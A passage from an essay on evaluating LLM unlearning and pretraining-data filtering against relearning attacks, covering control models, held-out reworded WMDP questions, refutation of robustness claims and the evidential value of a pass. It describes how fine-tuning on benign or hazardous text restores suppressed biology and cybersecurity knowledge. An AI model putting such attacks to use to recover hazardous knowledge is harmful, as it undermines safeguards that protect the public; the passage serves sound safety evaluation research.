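If the estimate is roughly right, the cybersecurity forget set is better for finding hidden knowledge than for teaching new knowledge. An unlearned model that regains most of its score after training on this set must be recovering knowledge the text doesn't contain. But the set would be a weak attack on a model that had never learned the subject. A model whose training data was filtered to remove cybersecurity material could pass because the attack text lacked the answers, and the developer might mistake that for a strong safeguard. In biology, the forget set includes papers the questions were based on, so a rise in the score is harder to interpret,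 but a pass is stronger evidence that the safeguard works.

A control model can separate the two effects. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions the models had been made to forget, and did the same to a model that had never seen any of the 400. They measured the average probability each model gave to the correct answers.

| Model | Rise after fine-tuning | Rise beyond the control |
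|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the material | 0.05 | – |
| SHRED | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO, another unlearning method | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The control's rise shows how much a model could learn from the 40 examples alone, so most of RMU's rise must have come from knowledge that the unlearning had left in place. The same control for hazardous biology would require a model that had never learned the subject, and the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* come close.

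Testers can also keep the tested answers out of the attack text. In *RepSelect* (2026), researchers reworded 189 biology and 298 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and removed the knowledge behind all of them from a model. They then fine-tuned the model on the reworded versions of one half and tested it only on the other half. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a similar design, with 80% of the material for the attack and 20% for the test. After the attack, the cybersecurity score of a model unlearned with a version of RMU rose from 28.0% to 50.5%, while the biology score of a model unlearned with a different method rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%. Because the fields and methods both differ, these figures don't show which field is harder to protect.

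These tests don't require a gated corpus, because anyone can make the attack text from public questions. They are probably the best available substitute for one when testing unlearning. But they wouldn't work on a filtered model, because learning the answers to some questions doesn't teach the model unrelated facts it never knew.

### When one success refutes a claim

A claim of robustness covers every text an attacker might use. If *C* is the set of those texts and *t* is the highest acceptable score, the claim is that

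post-attack accuracy with text *c* ≤ *t*, for every *c* in *C*

One text that pushes the score above *t* refutes this claim, even if the text is harmless. To support the claim, a tester has to try the text that would raise the score the most, or something close to it. Critics can therefore often refute the claim with public text, while the safeguard's developers may need hazardous text to support it.

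The reasoning about refutation works well for circuit breaking, which was meant to suppress knowledge. WikiText contains almost none of that knowledge, yet the score still went up. The reasoning works less well when a score can rise for some other reason.

An attack can raise a model's hazardous-knowledge score by repairing general damage from unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports attacks on many unlearned models, 16 of which regained more than five points of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning had damaged one of the 16 so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning raised that accuracy to 54.5% and the hazardous-knowledge score by 16.5 points. The researchers concluded that the attack had partly repaired the whole model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge, the only such case they found. This distinction matters less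 to an attacker than to a scientist, because the attacker still gets a more capable model that knows more hazardous biology. The result refutes a claim that the hazardous-knowledge score would stay low, but it is weak evidence about whether the unlearning had hidden specific facts.

A score can also rise because the model has become better at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this when deliberately false biology text raised their filtered models' scores. Similarly, their attack that altered the filtered models' activations instead of their parameters worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in-the-blank version. Before declaring that a safeguard has failed, a tester should check that scores improve on more than one type of question.

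Luck is also a problem when testers try many attacks and report the worst result. Suppose a model guesses every answer. If a tester attacks it 40 times without teaching it anything, the highest score will typically be about 27.6% on the 1,273 biology questions and 29.6% on the 408 chemistry questions. A developer who promised to keep the chemistry score below 29% would probably appear to have failed. Testers can address this by repeating the most successful attack with new questions or by ignoring differences this small.

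Finally, a successful attack refutes a claim about a safeguard only if the claim covers that attack. Training on the test questions would raise almost any model's score without showing that it had learned the subject. Similarly, an attack that succeeds after 10,000 training steps doesn't refute a claim that the safeguard resists 500. If a developer claims only that a safeguard resists attackers who use public text, success with unpublished laboratory results wouldn't refute that claim.

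Publishing a corpus can therefore make a claim about a safeguard false without any change to the model. If the corpus contains information that attackers could not otherwise get, releasing it adds a text to *C* that the safeguard must now withstand. The effect is smaller for a collection of public papers, because attackers could already have collected them. Supporters of withholding can reasonably say that a public test doesn't have to include the most hazardous text as long as attackers don't have it. Supporters of open release can reply that a safeguard that relies on secrecy will fail if the text leaks, and that the developer can't recall the model.

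### How much a pass is worth

The requirement to use the strongest text is too strict if it means that anything less is worthless. A pass is evidence whenever a weak safeguard would probably have failed the same test. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a safeguard is fragile, and *d* the chance that the test breaks a fragile one. If the test never breaks a sound safeguard, then after a pass

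probability that the safeguard is fragile = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

The following figures are invented and start from a safeguard that is as likely to be fragile as not.

| Text used in the test | Chance of breaking a fragile safeguard | Chance the safeguard is fragile after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mild text, against unlearning | 60% | 29% |
| Hazardous text, against unlearning | 95% | 5% |
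| Mild text, against filtering | 5% | 49% |

Mild text often brings back knowledge that unlearning has hidden, so it is useful for testing unlearning, but it provides almost no evidence about filtering. The case for giving testers hazardous text is therefore strongest for filtering, the type of safeguard that has held up best so far.

Nobody can be sure which text makes the strongest attack. The WMDP research papers are a good candidate in biology, but Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that questions and answers might sometimes work better. An attacker could also combine several sources, change their order, or use documents from outside the WMDP topics. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their own attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

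In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that some safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning fail even without any fine-tuning.

Given these differences, it makes sense for testers to start with public text in several formats, including general text, ordinary writing on the subject and reworded test questions. If any of these breaks the safeguard and the result holds up on new questions, testers don't need the gated corpus. If the safeguard survives, a tester with access can try the hazardous text, ideally including some that the developer never used, and run the same attack on a control model. Most unlearning methods tested so far would have failed at the first stage, while filtered models would have reached the second. For that second stage, the field has a shared hazardous corpus for biology but not for chemistry.
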